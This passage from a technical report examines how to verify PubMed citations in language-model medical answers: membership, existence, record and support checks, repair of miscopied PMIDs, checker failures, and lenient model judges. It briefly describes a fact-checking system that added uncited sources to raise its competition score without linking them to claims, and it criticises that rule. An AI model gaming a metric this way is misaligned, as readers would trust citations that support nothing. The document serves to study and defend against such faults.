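    if the sentence contains no citation:
        report "no citation"
    for each identifier inside a citation:
        remove spaces, brackets and labels such as "PMID" or "PUBMED:"
        if what remains is not a number of 1 to 8 digits:
            report "unreadable"
        else if it is in allowed:
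            report "in the set"
        else:
            report "not in the set"

if any identifier is "unreadable" or "not in the set":
    flag it, block the answer, or have the model write it again
```

The comparison takes at most ten lookups per identifier and needs no network connection. Reading the identifiers correctly is harder, because models don't keep to one format. Tuned v0.2 usually put one PMID in each pair of brackets, but in its answer on pre-eclampsia it once put two in the same pair, separated by a semicolon. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system for writing fact-checking articles whose model sometimes doubled the brackets, closed a round bracket with a square one, or nested one citation inside another. The system uses fixed rules to clean these up and split citations that name several sources, which recovers citations that the competition's scoring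 program would otherwise discard.

If the article mentions a source's file name without citing the source, that system adds the source to the citations. This rule would be a mistake in medicine because it improves the score without connecting the source to any claim.

A program can't recognise a PMID by its length. The National Library of Medicine's *elements descriptions* give "10" as an example of a complete PMID, so the 270 in "270 minutes a week" could also pass for one. The program should look for PMIDs only inside citations. It also has to distinguish PMCIDs from PMIDs, or it will report an identifier as hallucinated when the model has only used the article's other number.

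The list of allowed PMIDs should come from the system's record of the articles it sent to the model. PubMed changes every day, so repeating the search later may return different articles and cause a correct citation to fail the check.

In systems where the model searches repeatedly, the retrieved set isn't fixed, so the list has to include everything the search tool returned for the question. Saglain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, applied this rule to two small Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, as they checked 100 biomedical claims. The models could search PubMed up to four times per claim and received up to five abstracts per search. One model never cited a PMID that the tool had not returned, and the other cited such a PMID for 2.6% of the claims where it cited anything. The rule needs more care with open web search, because a page often lists the PMIDs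 of related articles whose abstracts the model never received.

### What to do with a wrong number

Flagging is the mildest response. The system prints the answer but marks the bad citation, so the doctor knows not to rely on it. Blocking the answer is safer, but with tuned v0.1 it would have withheld about one answer in twelve, most of which also had other citations with correct PMIDs. A system could instead delete only the wrong number, but the claim would then have no source, and the doctor might take it for general knowledge.

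Asking the model to answer again works well if the errors are random. An answer from tuned v0.1 with four references had about an 8.4% chance of containing a wrong identifier. If a second attempt independently had the same chance, only 0.7% of answers would fail twice. But the attempts are probably not independent. A question whose retrieved PMIDs share many digits is just as hard the second time, and at temperature 0 the model will normally repeat its answer exactly. Reordering the abstracts or giving the model the list of allowed PMIDs would at least vary the second attempt. The system also needs a limit on attempts, since some models keep proposing references that a checker has already rejected, as gpt-5-nano did with web addresses.

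### Why a real PMID proves little

An *existence check* looks up a cited PMID in PubMed and passes it if it opens any record. This is attractive because it works without a retrieved set. Owkin, a company that builds AI for biomedical research, explains in its help page *How dow we ensure a proper and deterministic retrieval of citations* that its product retrieves PubMed abstracts and makes sure that the PubMed IDs it returns exist. Owkin acknowledges that an answer may still not match the content of the articles, though it describes the risk as low, and adds that its daily tests could do more to analyse whether an answer uses the retrieved IDs.

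The existence check is weak because PubMed has used nearly all the numbers up to its latest PMID. Estimating the share used requires the number of records and the highest PMID at about the same date.

The National Library of Medicine publishes its yearly copy of PubMed in files of about 30,000 records. A table from the library lists 36,555,430 records for the December 2023 copy. The latest copy has 1,334 files (NLM Technical Bulletin, *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released*, 2026), or about 40.0 million records. The previous one had 1,274 files (NLM Technical Bulletin, *PubMed 2025 Baseline Released*, 2025), so PubMed is growing by about 1.8 million records a year. At that rate, it would have had roughly 41.2 million by mid-August 2026.

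*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Yang, Ko and Woo, was published on August 19, 2026. Its PMID, 42618044, is recent enough to stand in for the highest one. Dividing the estimated 41.2 million PubMed records by 42.6 million suggests that about 97% of PMIDs up to that number belong to existing records. Without an allowance for growth during 2026, the share would still be 94%. The remaining numbers include those of deleted records.

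The Danish study of exercise in pregnancy has the PMID 19055653. Each of its eight digits can be replaced by any of nine others, so there are 72 ways to get exactly one digit wrong. In 63 of them, the first digit is still 1 and the number is between 10 and 20 million. Of the nine that change the first digit, three give a number below 42.6 million, the range PubMed has reached: 29055653, 39055653 and 09055653, which becomes 9055653 when software drops the zero. If 97% of the 66 wrong numbers in that range are in use, 64 open a real article.

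An existence check would therefore catch about eight of the 72 possible errors, or one in nine. A membership check would catch all of them except those where the wrong number belongs to another retrieved article. If the 79 wrong identifiers from tuned v0.1 were all errors of this kind, an existence check would have found about nine. It would catch an even smaller share of missing-digit errors, since an eight-digit PMID that loses a digit becomes a number below ten million, well inside the range.

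The result of an existence check can also change with time. PubMed adds around 5,000 records a day. If a model had miscopied 42618044 as 42618944 on the day the article's record appeared, the wrong number might have matched no record that morning and an unrelated article the next day. An existence check is therefore most useful for the newest articles, but only for a short time after they appear.

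Saglain's experiment independently tests the 97% estimate. In one condition, the two Gemini models had to cite PMIDs from memory, without a search tool. Of the 335 PMIDs they gave, 327 (97.6%) led to a record in PubMed. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, compared each of those records with the claim it was cited for and found only three relevant. The PMID cited for a claim about the regulation of molecules involved in inflammation led to an article on children's eyeglasses, and one cited for a claim about headache and cognitive impairment led to an article about getting appointments at a health centre.

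Saglain concludes that the models cited real papers that were almost never relevant. But about 97% of numbers picked at random from the PMID range would also have matched a PubMed record. The models may not have been referring to particular articles, and the high rate of existing PMIDs may only reflect how many numbers in the range are assigned to records.

*OpenBioRQ* found similar results with models that could search. About 35 of 4,863 identifiers (0.7%) led to no record, while a far larger share led to papers that did not support the claim. In one example, a model reported that an mRNA vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and named the right trial, but the PMID it gave, 34407296, belonged to an ophthalmology study. This citation would pass an existence check, but a membership check would have caught it unless the search tool had also returned the ophthalmology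 study.

GLM-5.1 had the most missing records, and most of the identifiers it invented were clinical trial registration numbers. Checking whether an identifier exists is more informative when most possible values are unassigned, as with DOIs.

An existence check can be a useful addition to checking whether a cited PMID is in the retrieved set. A system that searches its own copy of PubMed may retrieve a record that the National Library of Medicine has since deleted. Its PMID passes the membership check, and only a lookup in the current database shows that a doctor can't open the record.

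### When a slip lands on another retrieved article

The membership check fails when a wrong number belongs to another article in the retrieved set. For ten articles with unrelated PMIDs, this is extremely unlikely. There are nine other articles, and the PMID of one of them would have to be among the 66 possible near misses:

9 × 66 / 42,600,000 ≈ 0.000014

So a one-digit slip could produce the identifier of another retrieved article in only about 1.4 of every 100,000 cases. Even in those cases, only one of the 72 possible slips would do so, so the overall chance for a random slip is about two in ten million.

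Articles on the same subject sometimes have related PMIDs, however. In the NCBI Handbook chapter *PubMed*, Canese and colleagues explain that publishers can submit a whole journal issue at once. An issue with 20 articles might get PMIDs 38412900 to 38412919. In 100 of the 190 possible pairs of these articles, the PMIDs differ in only one digit. The chance of this for two articles with unrelated PMIDs is about one in 650,000.

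A search can easily return two articles from the same issue, because journals often print an editorial alongside the trial it discusses, and some issues are devoted to one disease. Suppose the trial of cardolan, the invented migraine drug, has the PMID 38412907, and an editorial about it has 38412903. If a model citing the trial writes the last digit as 3 instead of 7, it produces the editorial's PMID. This is a swapped identifier, and it passes the membership check because the editorial was also retrieved.

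If the model makes errors by confusing one retrieved number with another, as the research on copying suggests, then with neighbouring PMIDs it is also much more likely to write the 3 than any of the other eight wrong digits. The check is therefore least reliable for the sets in which the model is most likely to make a mistake. A developer can find these sets in advance by comparing the ten PMIDs with one another, then check the answers based on them more closely.

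### What each check catches

Two other checks examine the article that the number identifies. A *record check* compares the title, authors or year in the answer with the PubMed record, and a *support check* tests whether the article's text establishes the claim. The table shows how each kind of check handles five faults.

| Fault | Membership check | Existence check | Record check | Support check |
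|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss identifier | Caught, unless the number belongs to another retrieved article | Mostly missed | Caught if the answer also names the article | Usually caught, because the wrong article is usually about something else |
| Swapped identifier | Missed | Missed | Caught if the answer also names the article | Caught unless the other article also supports the claim |
| Fabricated reference | Caught, unless it has a retrieved article's number | Caught only if its number opens nothing | Caught | Usually caught |
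| Blended claim with a retrieved article's PMID | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if the check covers every part of the claim |
| Missing citation | Listed, but with no way to tell whether the sentence needed one | Missed | Missed | Missed, since there is no source to test |

The membership check requires a PMID for each reference in the answer, because a reference with only a title has no number to compare.

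The last row matters because a program that only looked for wrong PMIDs would have passed all 527 answers that untuned v0.1 gave without references. Flagging every sentence without a citation would reveal the problem, but it would also produce many false alarms, because introductions and conclusions often need no source, and neither does a reply that none of the abstracts is relevant. A simple compromise is to pass an answer only if it contains at least one citation or declines to answer.

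Saglain's results also show how many irrelevant citations a membership check can miss. When the Gemini models could search, nearly all their citations came from the search results, so they would have passed the check. But Qwen3.8-27B judged only 269 of the 399 cited articles (67%) relevant to the claim. That figure depends on a single model's judgement, though the model did reasonably well on test cases, accepting 21 of 25 abstracts known to be relevant and rejecting all 25 that Saglain had paired with the wrong claim.

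### Repair by digit distance

If a model has miscopied a PMID, the correct one is still in the retrieved set and is probably the closest to what the model wrote. Software can look for it by counting the positions at which two numbers have different digits. Suppose an answer on pre-eclampsia cites 19055643, which is not in the set. GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same question cited five articles with eight-digit PMIDs:

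| Retrieved PMID | Positions that differ from 19055643 |
|---|---|
| 19055653 | 1 |
| 19916877 | 6 |
| 15466498 | 7 |
| 20121498 | 8 |
| 23836014 | 8 |

The first identifier is much closer to the cited one than the rest are, so the software can replace 19055643 with 19055653, which is quite likely the number the model was copying.

Comparing numbers position by position works only when they have the same length. If the model drops a digit and writes 1905653 instead of 19055653, every later digit moves one place to the left, and most of them no longer match. Edit distance is the smallest number of digit changes, insertions or deletions needed to turn one number into another, so these two numbers are one edit apart. It also works for the sixth article in GPT-4 Turbo's answer, whose seven-digit PMID, 2592903, is seven edits from 19055643.

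The software also needs a limit on how many digits can differ between a cited PMID and its match. Without one, it would match any number to a retrieved article, even a number the model made up. Suppose all ten retrieved PMIDs begin with 38, and the model, writing from memory, gets those two digits right and guesses the other six. The result would differ from a retrieved PMID by at most one digit about once in 1,800 cases, and by at most two digits about once in 80. Software that accepts two wrong digits can fix more copying errors, but it will also attach more invented numbers to real articles.

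#### Ties

Sometimes two retrieved PMIDs are equally close to the incorrect one the model wrote. If the retrieved articles include the cardolan trial (38412907) and its editorial (38412903), and the model writes 38412905, both differ from it by one digit. The software can't choose between them by comparing digits, so it has to leave the citation flagged or use another method, such as checking which abstract supports the sentence.

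A tie can occur even when the PMIDs aren't neighbouring numbers. In the earlier example of the trial and the safety study (38415520), the model that groups digits in threes wrote 38415507, which is equally far from both PMIDs. The model that writes single digits wrote 38415907, which is one digit from the trial's PMID and three from the safety study's, so the software would correctly restore the trial's PMID.

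Software is certain to find the right PMID after an error of up to *k* digits if every pair of retrieved PMIDs differs in at least 2*k* + 1 digits. If a wrong number were within *k* digits of two retrieved PMIDs, those two could differ in at most 2*k* digits. To guarantee the repair of one wrong digit, every pair must therefore differ in at least three digits, and for two wrong digits, at least five.

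A set of ten PMIDs contains 45 pairs. If the digits were random, about one set in 1,000 would have a pair too similar to guarantee that one-digit errors could be repaired. For two-digit errors, the figure would be about one in five. Close pairs would be somewhat more common in real sets because PMIDs from the same period start with similar digits. Most two-digit errors in a set with a close pair could still be repaired, since only certain combinations of wrong digits produce a tie between two PMIDs. But a cautious program would correct a single wrong digit automatically and require a further check when there are two.

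Such a program should be able to repair most of the wrong identifiers in the Mistral experiments, but the team did not try this. Measuring how often repair succeeds requires knowing which article the model was using for each sentence, and finding the closest number isn't enough to establish that.

#### Repairing the number on a false claim

Suppose the sentence with the wrong PMID is "Women who exercised for more than 270 minutes a week in early pregnancy had a lower risk of pre-eclampsia (19055643)." This is the invented claim that joins the Danish study's threshold to the New Haven study's result. Repair changes the number to 19055653, the Danish study's PMID, and the citation now passes the membership check.

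The repair removed the sentence's most visible fault, but the sentence is still false. Before the repair, a doctor who followed the citation would probably have reached an unrelated article and become suspicious. Now the link opens a study of exercise and pre-eclampsia whose abstract mentions 270 minutes, and a doctor in a hurry may stop there without noticing that the risk was higher above that amount.

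Repairing tuned v0.1's 79 wrong identifiers would have brought its count of hallucinated identifiers close to zero without correcting any blended text. A wrong identifier may also be a sign that the model had lost track of its source, and repair removes that sign unless the system keeps the original number.

The system should check that the article in a repaired citation supports the claim before displaying the citation as verified. Until then, it can show the reader both the original and corrected identifiers and mark the correction as a guess.

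### Errors made by the checker

A faulty checker can flag identifiers as hallucinated when they are not. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes how this happened in an audit of 50 survey papers on large language models. The first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations could not be traced to any publication. After a reader asked how that figure fit with others in the paper, İlter re-examined the method and withdrew the result in November.

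The original software extracted the references from PDF files. It classed 154 citations as having broken identifiers and labelled them confirmed hallucinations. In 116 of them, the software had joined the identifier to the text after it. PDF extraction often loses the space after a DOI, and the search pattern accepted letters, dots and slashes, so the match continued into the next words. In another 33, the software had cut the identifier short, leaving fragments such as "10.48550/ar". In total, 149 of the 154 had extraction faults, and the other five looked like complete identifiers.

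For the new audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files and checked them against four databases. None of the 939 citations that the first version had classed as untraceable was a fabricated reference. The new software automatically confirmed the works cited in 652 of them. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines.

The new audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, a rate of 0.14%. The first version had extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and the stored results listed each of those papers with an error rate of zero. Nine of the 13 fabricated references were in those papers. The first audit missed all 13 and raised hundreds of false alarms. The count of 13 is less certain than the extraction faults, because İlter judged most of the difficult references from the records that the software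 had found, and nobody independently repeated the assessment.

Two of the fabricated references had the correct identifier of a real paper but with an altered title and authors. Looking up the identifier confirms that the paper exists, which makes the reference seem more trustworthy.

The papers in this audit used DOIs and identifiers from the preprint website arXiv, but similar faults can affect a check on PMIDs. If software loses the space between a PMID and a year, 19055653 and 2009 become 190556532009. This error is easy to recognise because no PMID has twelve digits. A shortened PMID is harder to spot than a shortened DOI. If 19055653 loses its last digit, it becomes 1905565, which looks like a normal PMID and probably opens an article.

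Even without a PDF, a model can produce a shortened PMID if it reaches its length limit in the middle of the number. In a 400-token answer with four eight-digit PMIDs, each written one digit at a time, a cut at a random point would fall inside a PMID about 7% of the time. Bašaragin and colleagues limited the Mistral models' answers to 1,225 tokens and report that such limits often interrupted answers. They don't mention removing unfinished citations before counting the errors, so a few of the wrong identifiers may be correct PMIDs that the limit cut short. A checker can avoid counting these as errors by treating a number without a closing bracket at the end of an answer as unreadable.

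A membership check is safest when run on the model's original output, before other software turns it into a web page or a PDF. Even a small rate of misreading can produce far more false alarms than there are real errors. A service that gives a thousand answers a day with four references each produces 4,000 citations. At tuned v0.2's error rate, about three of them have hallucinated identifiers. If the checker misreads 1% of the correct ones, it raises about 40 false alarms, and more than nine in ten of its warnings are wrong. If the service then has the model rewrite every flagged answer, it discards dozens of good answers a day.

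An existence check can also go wrong because it depends on an outside database. PubMed limits how many requests a program can send in a given time, and poorly written software can mistake a refused request for a missing record. *OpenBioRQ* made this mistake at first and overestimated the number of fabricated identifiers more than tenfold. Its corrected check has three outcomes instead of two: the record exists, the database replies that it has no such record, or the request fails and the check tries again. Only the second outcome counts as a missing identifier.

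İlter adopted the same distinction between "not found" and "not checked". In the new audit, eight of the 9,281 references were "not checked" after the automatic pass, because either a lookup failed or the entry contained too little text to search. A medical system that checks whether references exist also needs this third label. Otherwise, when PubMed is briefly unavailable, it will either pass all the references or report them all to doctors as false.

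## Checking the record and the claim behind a valid identifier

Membership and existence checks test only the identifier. To find the faults they miss, software has to open the record it points to. A record check compares the record's details with the reference in the answer, and a support check compares the record's text with the claim.

### Comparing a reference with its record

To run a record check, software fetches the PubMed record for the cited PMID. It converts the cited title and the record's title to lower case and replaces punctuation with spaces. It then computes a similarity score. One simple score is the number of distinct words that appear in both titles, divided by the number that appear in either. Identical titles score 1, and titles with no common word score 0. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the software reports a mismatch.

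The threshold is hard to choose because chatbots often shorten titles, as ChatGPT-5 did in the orthopaedic study. Suppose an answer cites the New Haven study of exercise and pre-eclampsia as "Physical activity and risk of preeclampsia". All six words occur in the study's real title, which has 11 different words, so the score is 6/11, or 0.55. The Iowa study's title also has 11 different words, including the same six, so its score is the same. The software accepts the reference with either study's PMID if the threshold is 0.5, and rejects both PMIDs, including the right one, if it is 0.6. Only the other fields can separate the two studies, since Saftlas and colleagues published theirs in 2004 and Spracklen and colleagues in 2016.

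Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, describe a checker that compares a reference's title, authors, venue, year and identifier with records it finds online. Titles must match strictly, but the checker accepts variant forms of authors' names and changes in venue and year when a preprint becomes a journal article. Each field scores 1 or 0, and the verdict is the product of the scores, so a wrong identifier alone makes an otherwise correct reference to a real article "fake".

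The team tested the checker and several general models on two sets of references. They made the faulty references in the first set by altering real ones, for example by replacing a technical term in the title, adding an author or inventing a DOI. The second set contained faults that had occurred naturally in manuscripts.

| Checker | Altered set: faulty references caught | Altered set: sound references wrongly flagged | Natural set: faulty references caught | Natural set: sound references wrongly flagged |
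|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in the first set but nearly half of the 2,889 in the second. The sound references in the first set came from official bibliographic entries, whereas those in the second had the gaps and untidy formatting of real manuscripts. GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72% of the faulty references in both sets, and Shi and colleagues argue from this that their altered references are realistic. But GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of the sound references in the first set and 47% in the second. The altered references may well be realistic, but the sound references in the first set were too clean to test a checker properly.

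CiteAudit's false-alarm rate of 5.2% is still high if most references are correct. If 20 references in 1,000 are faulty, the checker would catch 19 of them but also flag about 51 correct ones.

### The *Lancet* audit

The largest use of a record check so far is an audit that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined about 2.5 million papers, with 125.6 million references, in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to February 18, 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), 97.1 million of the references had a PMID, and the team excluded the other 23%.

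CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes software that fetched the PubMed and Crossref record for each PMID and scored how similar it was to the citing paper's description. A series of filters then removed false alarms, such as mismatches caused by informally abbreviated titles. The software searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The team classed a reference as fabricated if it was in none of these databases, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

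That is about one reference in 24,000, so the filters were necessary. At CiteAudit's false alarm rate, the software would have wrongly flagged about five million references. The audit's precision, the share of flagged references that were fabricated, was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 were probably false alarms.

The software's recall, the share of all fabricated references that it found, is unknown. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists this among the audit's limitations. Filters strict enough to remove nearly all false alarms may also have removed real fabrications. If the software found only half of the fabricated references, the true number would be about 7,400. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an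 organisation that produces systematic reviews, notes that the team validated its method on 500 records but gave few details of how it worked.

The team counted a real article with a wrong identifier as a reference error, not a fabrication. If a paper gave the Danish exercise study's correct title with the PMID 19055643, the software would find a mismatch, search for the title and find the study under 19055653. CiteAudit would classify the same reference as fake, so the two projects' counts are not comparable.

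The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These references cite articles that don't exist, so the rise isn't evidence that miscopied PMIDs have become more common.

The audit also covered published papers, not chatbot answers. Authors and editors had a chance to remove bad references first, and many of the PMIDs may not have come from a language model. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article pointed out that few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so publishers or PubMed Central probably added most of them with matching software. That software could have given an invented title the PMID of a similar article. If so, the 23% of references without a PMID may include many invented ones that the software could not match.

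Careful reading alone would not have exposed many of the fabrications. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were invented, but they fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's authors works.

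### A PMID with nothing beside it

A record check requires a description to compare with the record, but many medical systems print only a PMID. If an answer ends a sentence with "(19055643)", software can fetch that record's title, but the answer gives no title to check it against.

Printing the fetched title in the answer lets readers see at once when a source looks wrong, such as a paper on dental implants cited for a sentence about pregnancy. It doesn't help the software detect the mismatch, because the software would be comparing the record with itself.

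A developer can tell the model to write the first author and year with each PMID, as in "Østerdal 2009, 19055653", so that they can be checked against the record. A near-miss identifier will nearly always lead to a record with a different first author. The year alone is a weaker test because articles with neighbouring PMIDs often appeared in the same year.

In a system with a fixed retrieved set, the record check is useful mainly because it can expose swapped identifiers, which pass a membership check. But it works only if the name and the number come from different articles. A model that has confused two abstracts may copy both the name and the number from the wrong one, and the citation then passes the record check.

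### Comparing a claim with its abstract

A support check also works when the answer gives only a PMID. VerifAI splits the answer into claims, fetches the abstract cited for each one, and passes the claim and abstract to a small model that labels the pair "support", "contradict" or "no evidence". The model needs little medical knowledge because it only judges whether the claim follows from the abstract. Košprdić and colleagues colour the answer's supported sentences green, partly supported ones orange, contradictions red, and sentences without a reference grey. When a reader points at a sentence, the closest sentence from the abstract appears, so the reader can overrule the label.

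Splitting the answer matters for blended claims. In the invented sentence that joined the two cardolan trials, the trial in adults supports the claim about migraine days but not the one about dizziness. If the verifier judged the sentence as a whole, it might miss the unsupported half because the sentence shares many words with the abstract.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a framework of this kind that also revises the answer, and finds that it helps smaller models most. The paper also cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations much more when these were presented as separate claims with links to guidelines, though the added trust is a benefit only if the links and labels are right.

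#### How accurate VerifAI's verifier is

Košprdić and colleagues trained the verifier on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that experts had compared with abstracts. The cleaned dataset had 1,213 claim-abstract pairs, of which the team set aside 122 for the final test. They then tested the verifier on HealthVer, a collection of claims about COVID-19. Their main measure was F1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

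| Correct label | Labelled correctly on SciFact | Labelled correctly on HealthVer |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 88% | 25% |
| Contradict | 78% | 15% |
| No evidence | 95% | 94% |
| Average F1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

On unfamiliar material, the verifier usually labelled claims "no evidence". It recognised only a quarter of the supported claims in HealthVer. More than half of its "no evidence" labels were wrong, as were three in ten of its "support" labels. The version in the finished system, trained on more data, reached an F1 of 0.48.

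Neither test closely matches the verifier's everyday use. HealthVer's claims come from web search results, and its evidence consists of statements extracted from papers. VerifAI's claims paraphrase whole abstracts, and in that respect are more like SciFact's. But the HealthVer result shows that a score of 0.88 can fall by half when the wording and subject change, so a hospital would need to test the verifier on its own questions before relying on it.

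The team also tested the verifier on VerifAI's own answers, where its labels matched those from GPT-4 or GPT-4o on 81% to 84% of the pairs. No experts labelled these pairs. When the verifier reported a contradiction, the GPT labels matched at most 19% of the time, so most of its red warnings may be false alarms.

The paper's abstract presents the verifier as better than GPT-4 on HealthVer, but the comparison used the 122 SciFact pairs. The verifier labelled 108 of them correctly and GPT-4 about 99. That is a respectable result for a small model that a company can run itself, though a lead of about nine pairs in such a small test could partly be luck.

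The verifier's errors on SciFact show why contradictions are difficult to detect. One claim said that the most common side effects of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, are cardiovascular. The abstract contradicted this by naming gastrointestinal effects as the most common, but it didn't use a word like "not", and the verifier returned "no evidence". In four other cases, the verifier labelled a contradicted claim as supported, often because the two texts shared many words. Sahoo and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same weakness in similar models.

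Blended claims are particularly likely to cause this error. The invented sentence that women who exercised for more than 270 minutes a week had a lower risk of pre-eclampsia matches the Danish abstract in threshold, subject and outcome, and only the direction of the effect is wrong.

### When the verifier gets the wrong abstract

Suppose an answer correctly reports that Danish women who exercised for more than 270 minutes a week had a higher risk of severe pre-eclampsia, but cites 19055643 instead of 19055653. The software fetches the abstract for 19055643, which is unlikely to mention exercise, and the verifier returns "no evidence", even though the abstract that supports the claim was in the model's input.

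A doctor who sees this label may reject a sound finding, and a developer who counts such labels may try to stop the model from inventing claims when it is actually miscopying numbers. With tuned Mistral v0.1, even a perfectly accurate verifier would check the wrong abstract for about 2% of citations.

A swapped identifier can produce an even more misleading label. If a true claim that cardolan helped adults cites the trial in adolescents, the verifier may label the claim as contradicted, and the reader will see it in red.

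To find the cause, software can first run a membership check, then compare each failed claim with all ten retrieved abstracts. If another abstract supports the claim, the PMID is probably wrong. If two abstracts each support half of it, the sentence may need a second citation. If no abstract supports any of it, the claim probably came from the model.

The extra comparisons create more chances for error. On SciFact, the verifier mislabeled 5% of the "no evidence" pairs. If its errors were independent, an unsupported claim would have up to a 37% chance of at least one such error across the other nine abstracts. The software should therefore treat support from another abstract as a suggested correction and show the reader the matching sentence.

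### SourceCheckup and BioGen

Larger tests measure how often a system's sources support its claims, regardless of why some fail to. SourceCheckup, an automated framework from Stanford University, generates medical questions, collects models' answers with their web sources, and judges whether the sources support each statement. An early version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), found that models without web access gave working addresses 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search did not invent addresses, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that its sources did not support.

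*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, published by Wu, Wu and colleagues in 2025, reports that 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers lacked full support. If unsupported statements were spread at random, only 24% of answers with four statements would be fully supported. The actual share was about half, so unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. These models are now old, but the results show that a working link is poor evidence that a source supports the claim.

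In the TREC BioGen track, experts made the judgments. The 2024 event had 65 questions, 25 of them based on SourceCheckup's collection. Instructions from OHSU (Oregon Health & Science University) told assessors to select a relevant sentence from each cited document and then decide how the document related to the claim. Gupta and colleagues define the four labels:

- *Supports*: at least one sentence in the document agrees with the claim, and none contradicts it.
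- *Contradicts*: at least one sentence disagrees with the claim.
- *Neutral*: the document is on the topic but can neither confirm nor refute the claim.
- *Not relevant*: the document has no bearing on the claim.

For the 2025 event, Gupta and colleagues report complete expert judgments for 17 sets of answers to 30 questions from the public. A University of Amsterdam entry using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest share of supportive citations, 92%, but only 74% of its sentences had a supportive citation. The same team's entry with a 70-billion-parameter model had supportive citations for 88% of its sentences, although only 79% of its citations were supportive. A system can raise its share of supportive citations by citing less often, so evaluators need both figures.

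In the smaller Amsterdam model's answers, 97.4% of the cited articles were scored as relevant to the question, so at most about 2.6% could have come from near-miss identifiers that led to unrelated articles.

### Language models as judges

Expert judgments are expensive, so the BioGen organisers also had a language model, Llama 3.3, label the citations. Its support rate was higher than the experts' for all 17 sets of answers.

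| Entry | Supportive citations, experts | Supportive citations, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| University of Amsterdam, Llama 8B | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| Team "dal", DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Team "hltcoe-rerank", GPT-5 | 70.0% | 94.5% |
| Team "GEHC" | 51.7% | 94.4% |
| Organisers' baseline | 45.0% | 77.8% |
| Average of all 17 | 63.0% | 88.8% |

On average, the experts found that 37% of citations did not support the sentences they were attached to, compared with 11% when Llama 3.3 did the grading. Yet the two sets of grades ranked the entries similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 (1 would mean the same order). Llama 3.3 was therefore useful for comparing systems but much too lenient for certifying a citation. It also graded GE HealthCare's later entry, so the reported figure of 98.77% of sentences with a supportive citation is probably too high.

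*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* found the same leniency in a smaller test, in which 15 annotators examined 80 claims from generated research reports. They agreed with a language model 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, and 69% of the time on whether the claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the model accepted a claim that the annotator had rejected. Unclear wording accounted for some of the disagreement. The two agreement rates rose to 81% and 75% without the claims from one system that were hard to interpret.

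SourceCheckup's judge did better, agreeing with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. But a judge with that level of agreement could still miss many unsupported statements. If 30 of every 100 statements are unsupported, and all 12 disagreements are cases where the judge was too lenient, it misses 12 of the 30. An evaluation should therefore report the share of unsupported statements that the judge catches, as well as its overall agreement with experts.

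Human judgments vary too. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two language models rated answers about biomedical claims. At least three of the four raters agreed on only 45% of the evidence-support ratings, and one of the models rarely agreed with either student on the verdict. The paper's main result is the ratings on which the students agreed, and it does not use a model to settle their disagreements.

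A hospital could use a language model to screen every answer and have doctors check a random sample of the citations the model accepts. If the doctors reject 10 of 100, about one in ten of the "supported" labels readers see is wrong.

### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, because they prevent the expensive ones from judging the wrong article.

| Step | Work for each citation | What it adds |
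|---|---|---|
| 1. Membership check | Up to ten comparisons | Finds hallucinated identifiers |
| 2. Existence and record checks | One database lookup and a text comparison | Finds deleted records, and swapped identifiers if the answer names the article |
| 3. Support check on the cited abstract | One run of a small model per claim | Finds unsupported claims, blended claims and many swapped identifiers |
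| 4. Support check on the other retrieved abstracts, for failed claims only | Up to nine more runs | Helps tell a wrong PMID from a claim with no source |
| 5. Review by a stronger model or a doctor | From seconds to minutes | Catches some of the verifier's errors |

If an answer has four cited claims and one fails, the third and fourth steps take 13 runs of the verifier. Comparing every claim with every abstract would take 40. Košprdić and colleagues acknowledge that even one run per claim slows the answer, although the software can do the runs in parallel. Larger models take longer. In tests by Shi and colleagues, CiteAudit needed about 11 seconds for ten references and GPT-5.2 needed nearly 50.

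A chatbot that answers from memory has no retrieved set, so checking has to start with the second step. This makes the record check much more important, and the chatbot should give a title or author with every PMID.

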